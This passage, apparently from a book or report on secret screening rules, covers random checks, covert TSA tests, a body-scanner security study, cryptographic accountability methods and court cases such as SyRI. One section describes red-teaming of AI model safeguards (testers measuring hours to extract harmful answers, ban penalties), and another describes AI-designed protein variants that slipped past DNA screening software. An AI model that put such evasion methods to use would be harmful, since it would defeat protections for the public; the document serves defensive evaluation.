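The sample has to be large enough to contain some offenders. Cnaf's 6,000 random inspections a year are enough to estimate the rate of something found in 18% of files to within about one percentage point. But in the earlier example of a million people and 100 offenders, 20 of whom the rule misses, a random check of 6,000 unflagged people would have only about an 11% chance of finding any of the 20. A tax or benefits office can therefore use random checks to measure how well its rule works, but an airport looking for terrorists can't.

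Nearly everyone inspected in such a sample is harmless. If an airport searched 5% of those million people at random, it would make 50,000 searches and expect to find five offenders, or one for every 10,000 searches. The secret rule in the same example needed 126 searches for each offender, and 251 after half the offenders it had caught learned to evade it. Even a badly compromised rule can therefore be much more efficient than random selection. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* makes the related point that police who frisked only high-risk people could recover almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people, particularly from minorities. This assumes that people who carry weapons don't learn how to look low-risk.

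The burden of random selection can end a program. The IRS long used random audits to estimate unpaid tax and update its secret formula for scoring returns. The audits examined returns line by line, and in 1995 the agency cancelled a large planned round after critics objected to the cost and intrusion. It later resumed random audits in a less demanding form.

### When the draw leaks early

In October 2012, news reports revealed that passengers could learn before they reached a US airport whether they would get a full or a limited check. The barcode on the boarding pass contained this information in unencrypted form. Airlines let people print their passes at home, so someone with a barcode reader could find out the result in time to change plans. The selection may have been perfectly random, but as in the game with two gates, randomness doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the result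 in advance.

*Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random*, a statistics-training website's response to the reports, pointed out that airports could roll a pair of dice at the checkpoint. They would still have to encode any risk-based criteria in the pass, and should encrypt them. The response also suggested printing false codes to mislead terrorists. That would bring back a secret that trial trips could expose, since a traveller would soon notice that the code didn't match the check he got.

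A late draw can also fail if people can still react to it. In the comments on *Randomness at Airport Security* (2007), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, one reader described how his family took kosher meat through Mexican customs, where a random light decided which travellers would have their bags searched. The light applied to one person at a time, so whoever got a red light left the bag with the meat behind, and a relative with a green light carried it through. The story is unverified. Customs officers could easily prevent this by assigning each bag to a traveller before the light comes on.

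The random choice of checkpoint locations is harder to keep secret because anybody can see the checkpoints. Once the police at LAX set up their barriers, an accomplice can drive around and report which roads are clear. After adopting ARMOR, the police began moving checkpoints during the day, which leaves an attacker less time to use such a report.

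## Testing a screening rule by trying to beat it

When offenders are too rare for random checks to measure what a system misses, an operator can run an adversarial test, in which authorised testers try to get past the screening and record how often they succeed. The result depends heavily on how the test is set up, and an easy test can make a poor system look good.

### Setting up the test

The operator first has to decide what counts as getting through. A tester beats a selection rule if it doesn't flag him, but he beats the whole system if he reaches his goal, even if something flagged him on the way. ABC News reported that during tests at US airports in 2015, an undercover agent got through a checkpoint even though he set off the metal detector, because the screener who then patted him down missed a fake bomb.

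Next, the operator decides what the testers will know. They may know only what any passenger knows, they may also have read the published policy, or they may have the full rule with its weights and cut-off. The operator should also decide whether the testers can practise beforehand.

Testers should have the same amount of time, money and attempts as the evaders the operator is worried about. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for an imaginary AI company that is worried about lone amateurs with less than $30,000. Its testers should be more competent on average than those amateurs, with similar resources and a good incentive to succeed. A tester on a flat fee has little reason to continue after a few failures.

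The trials then have to take place among normal traffic without the staff noticing. GAO described in 2019 how TSA's inspection office does this at airport checkpoints. The office warns the airport's security director only just before the tests begin. It tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because screeners who spot one test will tell the others. Headquarters staff build and hide the test items the same way every time, and each tester has a cover story for the trip. The office picks airports at random from the categories it wants to study, so it can also learn something from the results about airports it didn't visit.

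The office writes its rules for excluding trials before the test begins and follows them when scoring. For example, it excludes any trial in which the screener had already been tested with the same item. If it chose the exclusions afterwards, it could drop trials that made it look bad.

To fix the system, the operator has to know why each tester got through. A second TSA office, which tests screeners' performance, asks its testers to attribute every failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not taking the procedure seriously enough. GAO watched headquarters testers do this and found that they usually chose the same cause by default after ruling out the other two. Such records are a poor guide to whether more training would help.

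Finally, the operator retests with people who know about the repair, because testers who don't know will probably retry the method the repair was designed to stop.

### Counting the misses

If testers get through in 6 of 30 trials, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 8% to 39%. A true rate below that range would produce six or more misses less than 2.5% of the time, and one above it would produce six or fewer just as rarely. The table shows how the interval narrows with more trials.

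| Misses | Trials | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 20% | 8% to 39% |
| 20 | 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 60 | 300 | 20% | 16% to 25% |
| 67 | 70 | 96% | 88% to 99% |

The last row is the reported result of the 2015 airport tests. It comes from only 70 trials, but even the bottom of the interval is terrible.

TSA's inspection office ran 280 tests of a single scenario in fiscal year 2016, enough to estimate a miss rate to within about six percentage points if the tests were independent. The estimate would be less precise if many of the tests involved the same few screeners.

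If a system stops all 100 attempts to beat it, its true miss rate could still be nearly 3%. A system that misses 3% of attempts has a 0.97^100, or 4.8%, chance of stopping 100 in a row. In general, if n attempts all fail, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 / n at 95% confidence. An operator would need roughly 3,000 failed attempts, with no successes, to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

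This limit also applies only to the methods that the testers tried. If they try ten methods ten times each, and nine never work while the tenth works six times, the overall miss rate is 6%. An evader who finds the tenth method would succeed closer to 60% of the time. The operator should therefore report each method separately. It should also repeat the trials for the most successful one, because a high count can occur by luck. If all ten methods really worked 20% of the time, there would still be a 72% chance that at least one would succeed four or more times out of ten.

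### Comparing informed and uninformed testers

A test with testers who do not know the rule measures how well it works while it stays secret. If the rule may leak, the test result overstates how well the rule will work in practice. The table compares two imaginary rules.

| | Uninformed testers get through | Informed testers get through |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10% | 60% |
| Rule B | 25% | 30% |

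An operator that tested only with uninformed people would choose rule A. But A depends more on secrecy than B does, since knowing the rule raises a tester's chance of success by 50 percentage points under A and only 5 under B. If a share k of evaders know the rule, A misses 10% + 50% × k of them and B misses 25% + 5% × k. These rates are equal when k is one-third, so A is better only if more than two-thirds of evaders don't know the rule. Evaders who learn the rule by probing count as knowing it.

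A third group of testers, who have read only the published policy, would show how much the policy helps people beat the rule. If they do no better than testers who know nothing, the operator has little reason to hide the policy. If they do as well as testers who have the full rule, hiding the rule's weights achieves little.

This comparison can easily be wrong when the test is small. If 6 of 30 uninformed testers and 12 of 30 informed ones get through, the difference is 20 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the operator couldn't rule out that secrecy makes no difference. With 100 testers in each group and the same rates, the interval would be about 8 to 32 points.

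### Covert tests at American checkpoints

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, an independent watchdog inside the department, has tested airport screening for years. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015), John Roth, then the inspector general, told senators about a round of tests at eight airports of different sizes. He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight. He could not give the numbers, which were secret, but officials had already told ABC News that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests.

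The testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, which undercut the department's explanation for the failures, according to The Washington Times (2015). It also means secrecy did very little to help the screeners find things. If uninformed people get through 96% of the time, experts can improve on that by at most four percentage points.

The inspector general ran another round of tests in 2017. According to Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*, a source told ABC News that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark" and that the testers were again not security experts. Without the number of trials and the methods, outsiders cannot tell whether screening had improved since 2015 or the tests were easier.

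TSA's own results show how much a badly hidden test can inflate screeners' scores. Staff at each airport ran most of the tests, while teams from headquarters repeated some of the same scenarios. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At the checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap was larger than TSA considered acceptable. For checked bags, the gap was within TSA's limit.

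GAO identified some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint while they ran. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every locally run test that GAO observed. About 80 local teams also built their own test items from standard parts and parts they bought themselves, so some items were probably easier to find than others. TSA had nevertheless been reporting the local detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter.

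These tests mostly measured the search that ordinary passengers go through, so they reveal little about the rule that decides who gets a closer or lighter search. In fiscal year 2017, the office that tests screeners used 30 scenarios, only one of which involved the lane for passengers whom TSA considers low risk. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 had included 20 kinds of attack through that lane. A group that had used trial trips to find a member who isn't flagged would presumably send that person through that lane.

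The results are still useful for judging how much a profile has to achieve. Martonosi and Barnett guessed that ordinary screening detects 20% of attempts, which in their formula gives a 35% chance of stopping a terrorist. If it detects only 4%, as in 2015, the chance falls to 27%. Testing the profile itself would be much harder, because the testers would need identities and travel histories that the software treats as real.

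### The Secure 1000 body scanner

TSA used the Secure 1000, an X-ray scanner that shows objects under clothing, at airports from 2009 to 2013. The manufacturers of such scanners and the agencies that used them withheld the technical detail outsiders needed to evaluate them, on the grounds that releasing it could help attackers. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues were able to study the Secure 1000 for *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (2014) because they bought one on eBay. The seller had acquired it at a surplus auction from a US government facility in Europe, and it came with manuals and detailed schematics.

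The researchers, from three American universities, first tested the scanner as a naive attacker would, without adapting to it. The weapons and blocks of explosive that such a person would carry showed up clearly, much as they had when Sandia National Laboratories tested a prototype in 1991. The researchers then allowed themselves complete knowledge of the machine and as many trial scans as they wanted, and got guns, knives and imitation explosives past it. They did not measure how often this would fool a working screener, and their machine was an older version than the ones at airports.

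Official reports on the scanner left out even basic details, yet a blogger and two physicists used public information to work out attacks that Mowery and colleagues later confirmed. Hiding the details had therefore made public debate harder without preventing people from devising attacks. But the first attempts by Mowery's team at a new method often failed, and they needed repeated practice on the machine to make it reliable. They concluded that keeping scanners away from attackers might work even if everyone knew how the scanners operated.

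It would be difficult to keep attackers from getting access to a scanner. A second Secure 1000 remained for sale on eBay for months after the researchers bought theirs, and the staff who operate a scanner always have some access to it. Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, said the designers seemed to have assumed that attackers would have no machine to practise on (Patringenaru, 2014, *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners*).

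Shacham wanted public, independent tests to replace or at least supplement secret ones, partly because evaluators working for a manufacturer or its customers may have little incentive to find problems. They may also lack some necessary skills. For example, a team of physicists could easily miss a software flaw. Secret advice is also easy to lose. The Sandia report recommended additional scans in 1991, but TSA's procedures appear to have left them out.

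The case for independence seems stronger than the case for publicity. Independent testers sworn to secrecy could have found the same flaws if TSA had let them look, though TSA would also have had to act on what they found. Mowery and colleagues admit that they can't rule out TSA's claim that body scanners are the best available option for airports. They found serious weaknesses in the Secure 1000 but didn't test the alternatives.

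### Testing and repairing DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to flag requests for dangerous sequences. Researchers led by Microsoft tested this software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used AI to design more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the software failed to flag thousands of them.

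The researchers then spent ten months working quietly with others in the industry on a repair, which they sent to DNA companies worldwide before publishing. The repaired software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still be harmful. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* also notes that the repair is not perfect.

A test on a computer can include far more trials than any airport test and doesn't require anyone to make something dangerous. But a miss means only that the software failed to flag a design. The researchers had to predict which designs would work, so the 97% depends partly on those predictions. It also comes from one family of methods, and somebody who knows about the repair might look for a different one.

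### The UK's principles for AI safeguards

AI companies use safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what people ask it, to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the British government body published in February 2025, recommends that a company evaluate them in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, which kinds of attacker they have to stop, and what the company is assuming.
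2. List the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous people from using the system at all and those that maintain the others over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work. This can come from human testers, fixed sets of harmful requests or automated attacks, and outsiders should gather or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since people will find new ways past the safeguards after release.
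5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and let relevant outsiders criticise the reasoning. The institute also sees value in publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

The principles do not include a pass mark, so a company could follow all five steps and still set itself a very easy requirement. Clymer and colleagues, who include members of the institute, suggest measuring how much time testers spend for each harmful request they get the model to answer. The company can then ask how many real attackers would be willing to spend that long.

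Measuring results in time also lets a company combine tests of different safeguards. If it kept banning its testers' accounts, they would spend most of the test opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues propose instead telling testers when they would have been banned and adding a time penalty for each ban, based on a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get a new account. For example, if a tester needs 10 hours and would have been banned three times, and a new account takes 4 hours, the total is 22 hours.

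Turning hours into risk is harder because the company needs to know how long attackers would persist, and Clymer and colleagues rely on experts' estimates for this. It is much the same unknown as Martonosi and Barnett's deterrence threshold, and nobody has good data on either. The more practical part of the proposal may be that testers keep looking for weaknesses after release. The company must fix the weaknesses they find or restrict access before its estimate of the risk passes a limit it set in advance. Clymer and colleagues' example allows one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary.

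### Publishing the results

The obvious reason to withhold test results is that evaders can learn from them what works. Roth harshly criticized TSA but still thought it was right to classify the specific weaknesses and the analysis of the results.

Publishing even just a failure rate could do some harm. Martonosi and Barnett guessed that terrorists' deterrence thresholds are spread evenly from 25% to 75%. On that assumption, half of terrorists would attack if they thought they had a 50% chance of getting through, and all of them would if they believed a report that the chance was 96%. The report would double the share who attack without telling them anything about how to get through.

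Operators can also have reasons to keep the details of a test from the people being tested. In 2024 the UK institute planned to publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to the trade association techUK (2024). An AI company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass, just as screeners who recognise the test bag know when to be careful.

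The main argument for publishing is that operators often leave problems alone when nobody outside knows about them. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that TSA's own tests had shown failures similar to those of 2015. In 2014, Roth's office had found that checked-bag screening was no better than in 2009, although the government had spent $550 million on it since. In 2015, TSA set up a formal process for fixing such weaknesses. Its inspection office submitted nine, but by September 2018 the process had not resolved any of them, and in some cases it took up to seven months to decide who was responsible.

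Publicity did have consequences. TSA's acting head lost his job because of the June 2015 leak, according to The Washington Times. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Newly Declassified Report Documents TSA's Failure to Address Security Risks* (2019) describes how the committee's chairman used the public version of GAO's report to demand repairs. But removing a director does not in itself improve detection, and the reported failure rate was still very high in 2017. Confidential results can also bring a quick response if someone with authority takes them seriously. According to Roth, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a plan within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results in 2015.

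An operator can publish much of what outsiders need to judge a claim that its system works without explaining how the testers beat it. This includes the number of trials, what the testers knew, their budget and whether the operator has retested since the repair. Deciding when to publish the miss rate is harder. A tax office could probably publish it at once, while an airport with a 96% miss rate has good reason to wait until it has fixed the problem. The wait should have a deadline, or the operator could keep the result secret indefinitely by never making the repair.

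Mowery and colleagues reported their findings to the government and the manufacturer about three months before publishing, and left out a few details that would have helped someone without a machine to practise on. By then, airports had stopped using the scanner, but courthouses and prisons still used it.

The DNA researchers published their main findings but restricted the most sensitive data and methods. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the tiered access system the company set up with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. Scientists who want the restricted material have to say who they are and why they need it, and experts review each request. This lets some independent researchers check the work, but everyone else has to trust the people who approve requests.

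## How courts, auditors and flagged people can check a secret rule

The secrecy that makes a rule hard for evaders to study also makes its mistakes hard for anyone else to find. The rule may discriminate, rest on evidence as weak as that for the TSA's behaviour checklist, or suit the operator better than the public. Judges and auditors can check for these problems in private, and an operator can use cryptography to prove a few things about a rule without revealing it.

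### Whose interests secrecy protects

Suppose a benefits office can do ten quick paper checks in the time one field investigation takes. Each paper check has a 50% chance of finding a €300 error, so ten checks find an average of five errors, worth €1,500 in total. The investigation has a 30% chance of uncovering €20,000, or €6,000 on average. If the minister judges the office by the number of cases it finds, the office will prefer a rule that picks out small errors, and taxpayers can't see that choice if the rule is secret.

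In what economists call a principal-agent problem, an agent acts for a principal who has different interests and can't see everything the agent does. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats public agencies and some private companies as agents of the public. Cofone and Strandburg's 2019 article was about when people can game a published rule. They now argue that operators can use the fear of gaming, or a claim of trade secrecy, to hide bias and poor work, so a regulator shouldn't accept either justification without checking it. For example, New York City uses priority rules and random numbers to place children in schools. Parents can't change the random numbers, but officials have justified keeping the process from them partly by the risk of gaming.

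*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) presents an economic model in which an agent designs a prediction rule and a principal regulates it. For example, a hospital might overstate patients' risk of a heart attack and run more tests than they need, or a lender might understate its credit risks to borrow more. In the model, requiring rules simple enough to publish in full can reduce accuracy, and an audit aimed at the way the agent is likely to cheat works better than a general explanation of how the rule behaves on average.

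Cofone and Strandburg want regulators to start with a rule's error profile, their term for how its mistakes fall on different groups. An operator can publish this without revealing the rule. If the profile shows strong disparities, or mistakes that fall heavily on one side, the regulator would presume that the operator owes further disclosure. The operator could rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern. Otherwise it would have to reveal more, though it could show an auditor, instead of the public, the parts that people might game.

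An error profile contains more than the share of each group that the rule flags. The table describes an imaginary rule applied to three groups of 1,000 files.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with a serious error | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Files without one, flagged | 40 | 45 | 120 |
| Share of all files flagged | 20% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Share of harmless files flagged | 5% | 5% | 13.3% |

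The rule flags group A more often than group B, but its error rate is the same for both. It flags group C as often as group A, yet a harmless person in group C is almost three times as likely to face an inspection as a harmless person in group A. To fill in such a table, the office also needs to check a random sample of unflagged files.

This seems a good first test for benefits and lending, where errors are common enough to count. It would work less well at an airport. In the earlier example of 100 offenders among a million people, the rule wrongly flagged 9,999 people and missed 20 offenders. A regulator who compared those numbers would presume the airport was hiding something, even though the imbalance comes mainly from how rare offenders are.

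### The Dutch court that could not check the rule

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system that linked records from municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority to look for fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, and the state applied it only in areas it labelled problem districts. People who scored above a cut-off became the subject of a "risk report", which the ministry could keep for two years without telling them. Civil-liberties organisations sued in 2018, and the country's trade union federation joined them.

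The state described SyRI in outline. Officials gave points for each risk indicator, more for rare ones, and compared the total with a fixed cut-off. The state gave the example of a person who received social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance as a married one. It kept the actual indicators, the model and the data used in each project secret because citizens who knew them could adjust their conduct. It maintained that SyRI was a simple decision tree, that inspectors had validated the indicators in practice, and that officials could not penalise anyone based on a risk report alone. It also cited losses of €153 million from social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion from welfare fraud, which the claimants did not contest.

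The Hague District Court (2020) held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court agreed that fraud on this scale justified some intrusion into private life, and it did not object to risk profiles in principle. But it could not tell whether the state's description of SyRI was correct, because the state had given it nothing it could verify. It also could not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, or how anyone could rule out that the indicators were picking up poverty or immigrant background. No independent body checked before each project whether the project needed so much data.

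Human Rights Watch (2020) welcomed the ruling and wrote that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the risk model worked. The judgment is narrower than this suggests, because the court objected to secrecy without other safeguards to make up for it, and it refused to order the state to hand the model over. The court might therefore have accepted a secret model that an independent examiner had checked.

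According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019. A broader Dutch law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", took effect in March 2025.

### The British tribunals that read the criteria in private

Registrars in the UK must tell the Home Office, the interior ministry, about planned marriages in which a partner has limited or no immigration status. An automated triage tool rates these couples on eight criteria. Couples who fail have to wait longer to marry while officials investigate whether the relationship is genuine.

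In November 2020 Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked the Home Office for the tool's equality assessment and received it with the list of eight criteria blacked out. Three of the criteria later became known: the couple's age gap, how many trips they had taken together, and what the registrar noticed about their behaviour. The charity wanted the other five, but not their weights.

The Home Office argued that couples could change their behaviour to avoid meeting the criteria. It was also worried that organised criminals, who arrange sham marriages for money and coerce vulnerable people into them, could use the list to direct these people or sell them advice. The department gave the regulator further reasons in confidence. It had released the age gap criterion because age is a protected characteristic under discrimination law, and it thought the public should be able to see how it justified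 using age.

Public Law Project relied on two academic witnesses. Joseph Tomlinson, a law professor, cited Cofone and Strandburg's argument that people can't change some features, and can't game others with any confidence unless they know the weights. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, explained that a list of inputs is enough to check for direct discrimination, and that results broken down by nationality can give a first sign of indirect discrimination. The tool failed 20 to 25% of couples that included a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian, compared with about 10% for Indians and 15% for Pakistanis.

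Binns also explained how the tool could have inherited prejudice from its training data. If officials had always investigated couples with a ten-year age gap more thoroughly, they would have found more sham marriages among them, even if those marriages were no more likely than others to be shams. A tool trained on those results would treat the age gap as a warning sign.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces freedom of information law, sided with the Home Office in *Home Office* (2022). In *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal read the hidden criteria in private and dismissed the charity's appeal. It thought that people who knew the criteria could adapt their behaviour or answers to questions, and that evaders could piece together published information. It accepted that there would be some indirect discrimination, but doubted that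 the criteria would help anyone understand the discrimination, since the bias could also come from the registrars' referrals.

In *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), the Upper Tribunal judge also saw the criteria in a closed session and found no legal error, so five of the eight criteria stayed secret.

The tribunals had read the list of criteria, so they were better placed than any outside critic to judge whether people could game it. The known criteria also give the Home Office's argument some support. A couple can't change their ages, but somebody who arranges many sham marriages can pair people of similar ages, much as a terrorist group can pick a member who doesn't fit the airport's profile. A couple can also take several flights together, though that costs money.

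The First-tier Tribunal's reasoning on discrimination is less convincing. If the bias could come from either the registrars or the criteria, seeing the criteria would help identify which. The tribunal also pointed couples to their data-protection right to an explanation of automated decisions, but that right applies mainly to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and the tribunal stressed that people, not the tool, make the final decision about a marriage.

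The charity lost, but it quoted the tribunal's remark about indirect discrimination when it announced a challenge to the tool itself, in *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. Such a challenge can succeed without a ruling. In August 2020, before a planned court case, the Home Office agreed to drop a secretive traffic-light system for sorting visa applications, PoliticsHome reported in *Home Office to end use of 'racist algorithm' for UK visa decisions*.

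### What European law requires operators to explain

Airlines send booking records to police units in each EU country. The units compare the records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human-rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five in six of the people the automated checks flagged were false positives.

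The EU's Court of Justice upheld the scheme in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), but only by interpreting it narrowly, as limited to what was strictly necessary. While the authorities are dealing with a passenger, they don't have to reveal the criteria, but they must explain enough about how the system works for him to decide whether to sue. If he sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

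The exception could easily remove much of the rule's effect in terrorism cases. Even then, a judge sees the criteria, which the Dutch state had not allowed in the SyRI case. The court also barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weights without human review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the court's concern that nobody might be able to explain why such a program had matched a person, which would leave him without an effective remedy. Belgium's Constitutional Court applied the ruling in October 2023 and annulled parts of the national law.

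The same court dealt with a commercial secret in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked how the agency had reached this result, and it claimed the answer was a trade secret.

The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. An agency could instead tell a customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. If it believes the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves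 a trade secret.

Telling people what would have changed the result helps an honest borrower see which debt to pay off, but it helps an evader just as much by revealing the easiest way to avoid a flag. EU law lets governments restrict the right to an explanation to prevent crime or protect tax collection, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The ruling therefore gives a rejected phone customer a stronger claim to an explanation than it gives someone flagged by a fraud system.

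### Tax audits and French benefits

In the US, Congress has largely settled by statute whether the IRS must disclose how it selects tax returns for audit. Susan and Philip Long spent years trying to obtain IRS data on how well taxpayers complied with the law, and won an important appeal in 1979. The IRS feared that people could use such data to reconstruct its selection formula and then file returns that would escape an audit. In 1981 Congress provided that no law requires the release of audit-selection standards, or the data behind them, if the Treasury determines that this would seriously impair tax enforcement. The provision does not require weighing that harm against the public interest in disclosure, as a tribunal must under British freedom of information law.

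In 2023, a team of academics and Treasury economists led from Stanford University used confidential tax records to check the results of the IRS's secret rules for choosing whom to audit. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap was among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. The researchers traced the gap partly to the IRS's focus on wrongly paid credits rather than total unpaid tax.

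The IRS said its own early work supported the finding, and later in 2023 it promised to substantially reduce audits of people claiming the credit. This happened without anyone having to publish the formula, though the researchers needed privileged access to individual returns.

French law generally treats the code that public bodies use as a public document, but exempts material whose release would hamper the detection of offences. Cnaf cited the risk of fraud when it refused to release the scoring code then in use. Its decision to publish the 2026 model ended the practical dispute about that model, but did not settle La Quadrature du Net's discrimination case before the Conseil d'État. Because the weights are public, both sides can at least argue about the same formula, which neither the Dutch nor the British claimants could do.

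### Proving that a hidden rule was followed

Someone flagged by a secret rule may suspect that the operator made up the reason afterwards. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues accept that the rules for tax audits and airport searches may have to stay partly secret. They propose using cryptography to show that an operator fixed its rule in advance and applied it consistently.

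The operator starts by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It joins the text of the rule to a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string:

commitment = hash(rule, random number)

Nobody can work backwards from the string to the rule, and the operator can't find a different rule that produces the same string. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the only secret in the rule were a cut-off between 1 and 100, anyone could hash all 100 possibilities and see which matched.

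For each person screened, the operator then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the rule used to make the published string, applied to this person's data, gives this result. The proof reveals nothing else, and the person can check it on a computer. If the case goes to court, the operator can show the judge the rule and the random number, and the judge can confirm that they produce the published string.

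It is easier to see how this is possible with a rule that adds up weighted features. Instead of hashing the whole rule, the operator can commit to each weight w by publishing

C = g^w × h^r

where g and h are public numbers and r is a random number that hides the weight. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which recovering the powers is infeasible. Suppose the two weights are 3 and 2, and a person's features have values of 1 and 4, so the score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 4, or 11. Raising each commitment to the value of the feature and multiplying the results gives

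C₁^1 × C₂^4 = g^11 × h^(r₁ + 4r₂)

This is a commitment to 11, the person's score. She has calculated the commitment herself, although she can't open it to see the number. The operator now has to prove only that the number is above or below the cut-off, which standard techniques can do.

Kroll and colleagues apply similar methods to random selection. The operator commits to a secret number, and a public event, such as a lottery draw, later supplies a second one. A program uses both numbers to choose which cases to inspect. Evaders can't predict the selection without the secret number, and the operator can't rig it because it commits before the public number is known. After the inspections, the operator reveals its number, and anybody can rerun the program to check the selection.

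These methods prove that an operator applied its rule consistently, whether or not the rule is justified. An operator could commit to a rule that adds points for living in a poor district and truthfully prove that it applied the rule to everyone. The operator can also prove that nationality is not an input, but the rule may still use a feature that closely tracks nationality. The proof is valid even if the data are wrong, and it doesn't cover what staff do afterwards, such as when Cnaf's inspectors choose cases from a ranked list. A commitment would not have satisfied the court in The Hague, which wanted to know whether the indicators had any objective basis.

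A proof also doesn't stop people from probing the rule with trial cases. If a system hides the flag itself, the operator would have to put the result in a sealed envelope too, and the person would learn only that the rule had produced some result.

The method is probably most useful when combined with an audit. An auditor can privately test a rule for discrimination, but the operator could show the auditor one rule and use another. With a public commitment, the people the system screens can check that the rule in use is the one the auditor approved.

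### Matching against a list that neither side can read

When the secret is a list, such as one of dangerous DNA sequences, the data checked against it may also need to stay secret. A DNA company doesn't want to reveal its customers' orders, which may be commercially valuable, and whoever keeps the list doesn't want to reveal which sequences are dangerous. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit foundation, offers DNA companies free screening that keeps both the orders and the list secret.

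The company's software divides each order into short overlapping stretches. An order of 300 bases, the letters of the genetic code, contains 271 stretches of 30. The software turns each stretch into a number, x, and the check then has four steps:

1. The company raises x to a random power, r, and sends the result to a group of key servers.
2. The key servers raise it to a secret power, k, and send it back. Each server holds only a share of k.
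3. The company removes r, which leaves x^k.
4. It sends x^k to a database that stores every hazard on the list in the same scrambled form. If there is a match, the system flags the order.

For example, suppose x is 2, r is 3 and k is 2. The company sends 2³, or 8, and the key servers return 8², or 64. The company takes the cube root and gets 4, which is 2². The servers received only 8, and the company never learned k. Anybody could work out the powers in ordinary arithmetic, so the real system again uses a kind of arithmetic in which they can't.

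The company learns which of its orders match but can't read the rest of the list, and the database never receives the order itself. This protects both sides as long as the people who run the key servers don't conspire with whoever runs the database. Together they could scramble guesses at an order until one matched.

The list could omit a dangerous sequence or include a harmless one, and the matching would give the DNA company no way of knowing. SecureDNA also has to limit queries, because someone who submitted enough sequences could gradually reconstruct the list. In 2025 Alan Sherman and colleagues reported a weakness in how parts of the system identify each other that could, under some conditions, let an attacker get around those limits.

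Control of the list is a bigger problem when people disagree about what belongs on it. In 2021 Apple announced that it would use private matching to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos people uploaded from their iPhones. Critics objected that a government could force Apple to add other images, such as political ones, without users ever knowing. Apple planned to include only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had listed, but it abandoned the project in 2022. The problem is smaller for DNA screening because few people have a legitimate reason to order smallpox DNA, though experts can still disagree about less obvious sequences.

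### Who learns what

The table compares these arrangements by what each person finds out.

| Arrangement | Who sees the rule | What the flagged person learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed hearing | The judge | Whether the judge thinks the secrecy or the rule is lawful | The same, with some reasons missing |
| Vetted auditor | The auditor | Usually nothing about her own case | A summary, if the operator or the law allows it |
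| Delayed publication | Everyone, once the rule is out of use | Which rule flagged her, perhaps too late to appeal | The old rule |
| Aggregate error rates | Nobody outside | How often the rule wrongly flags people like her | The same |
| Commitment and proof | Nobody, unless a court opens it | That her result followed from the fixed rule | When the operator changed the rule |

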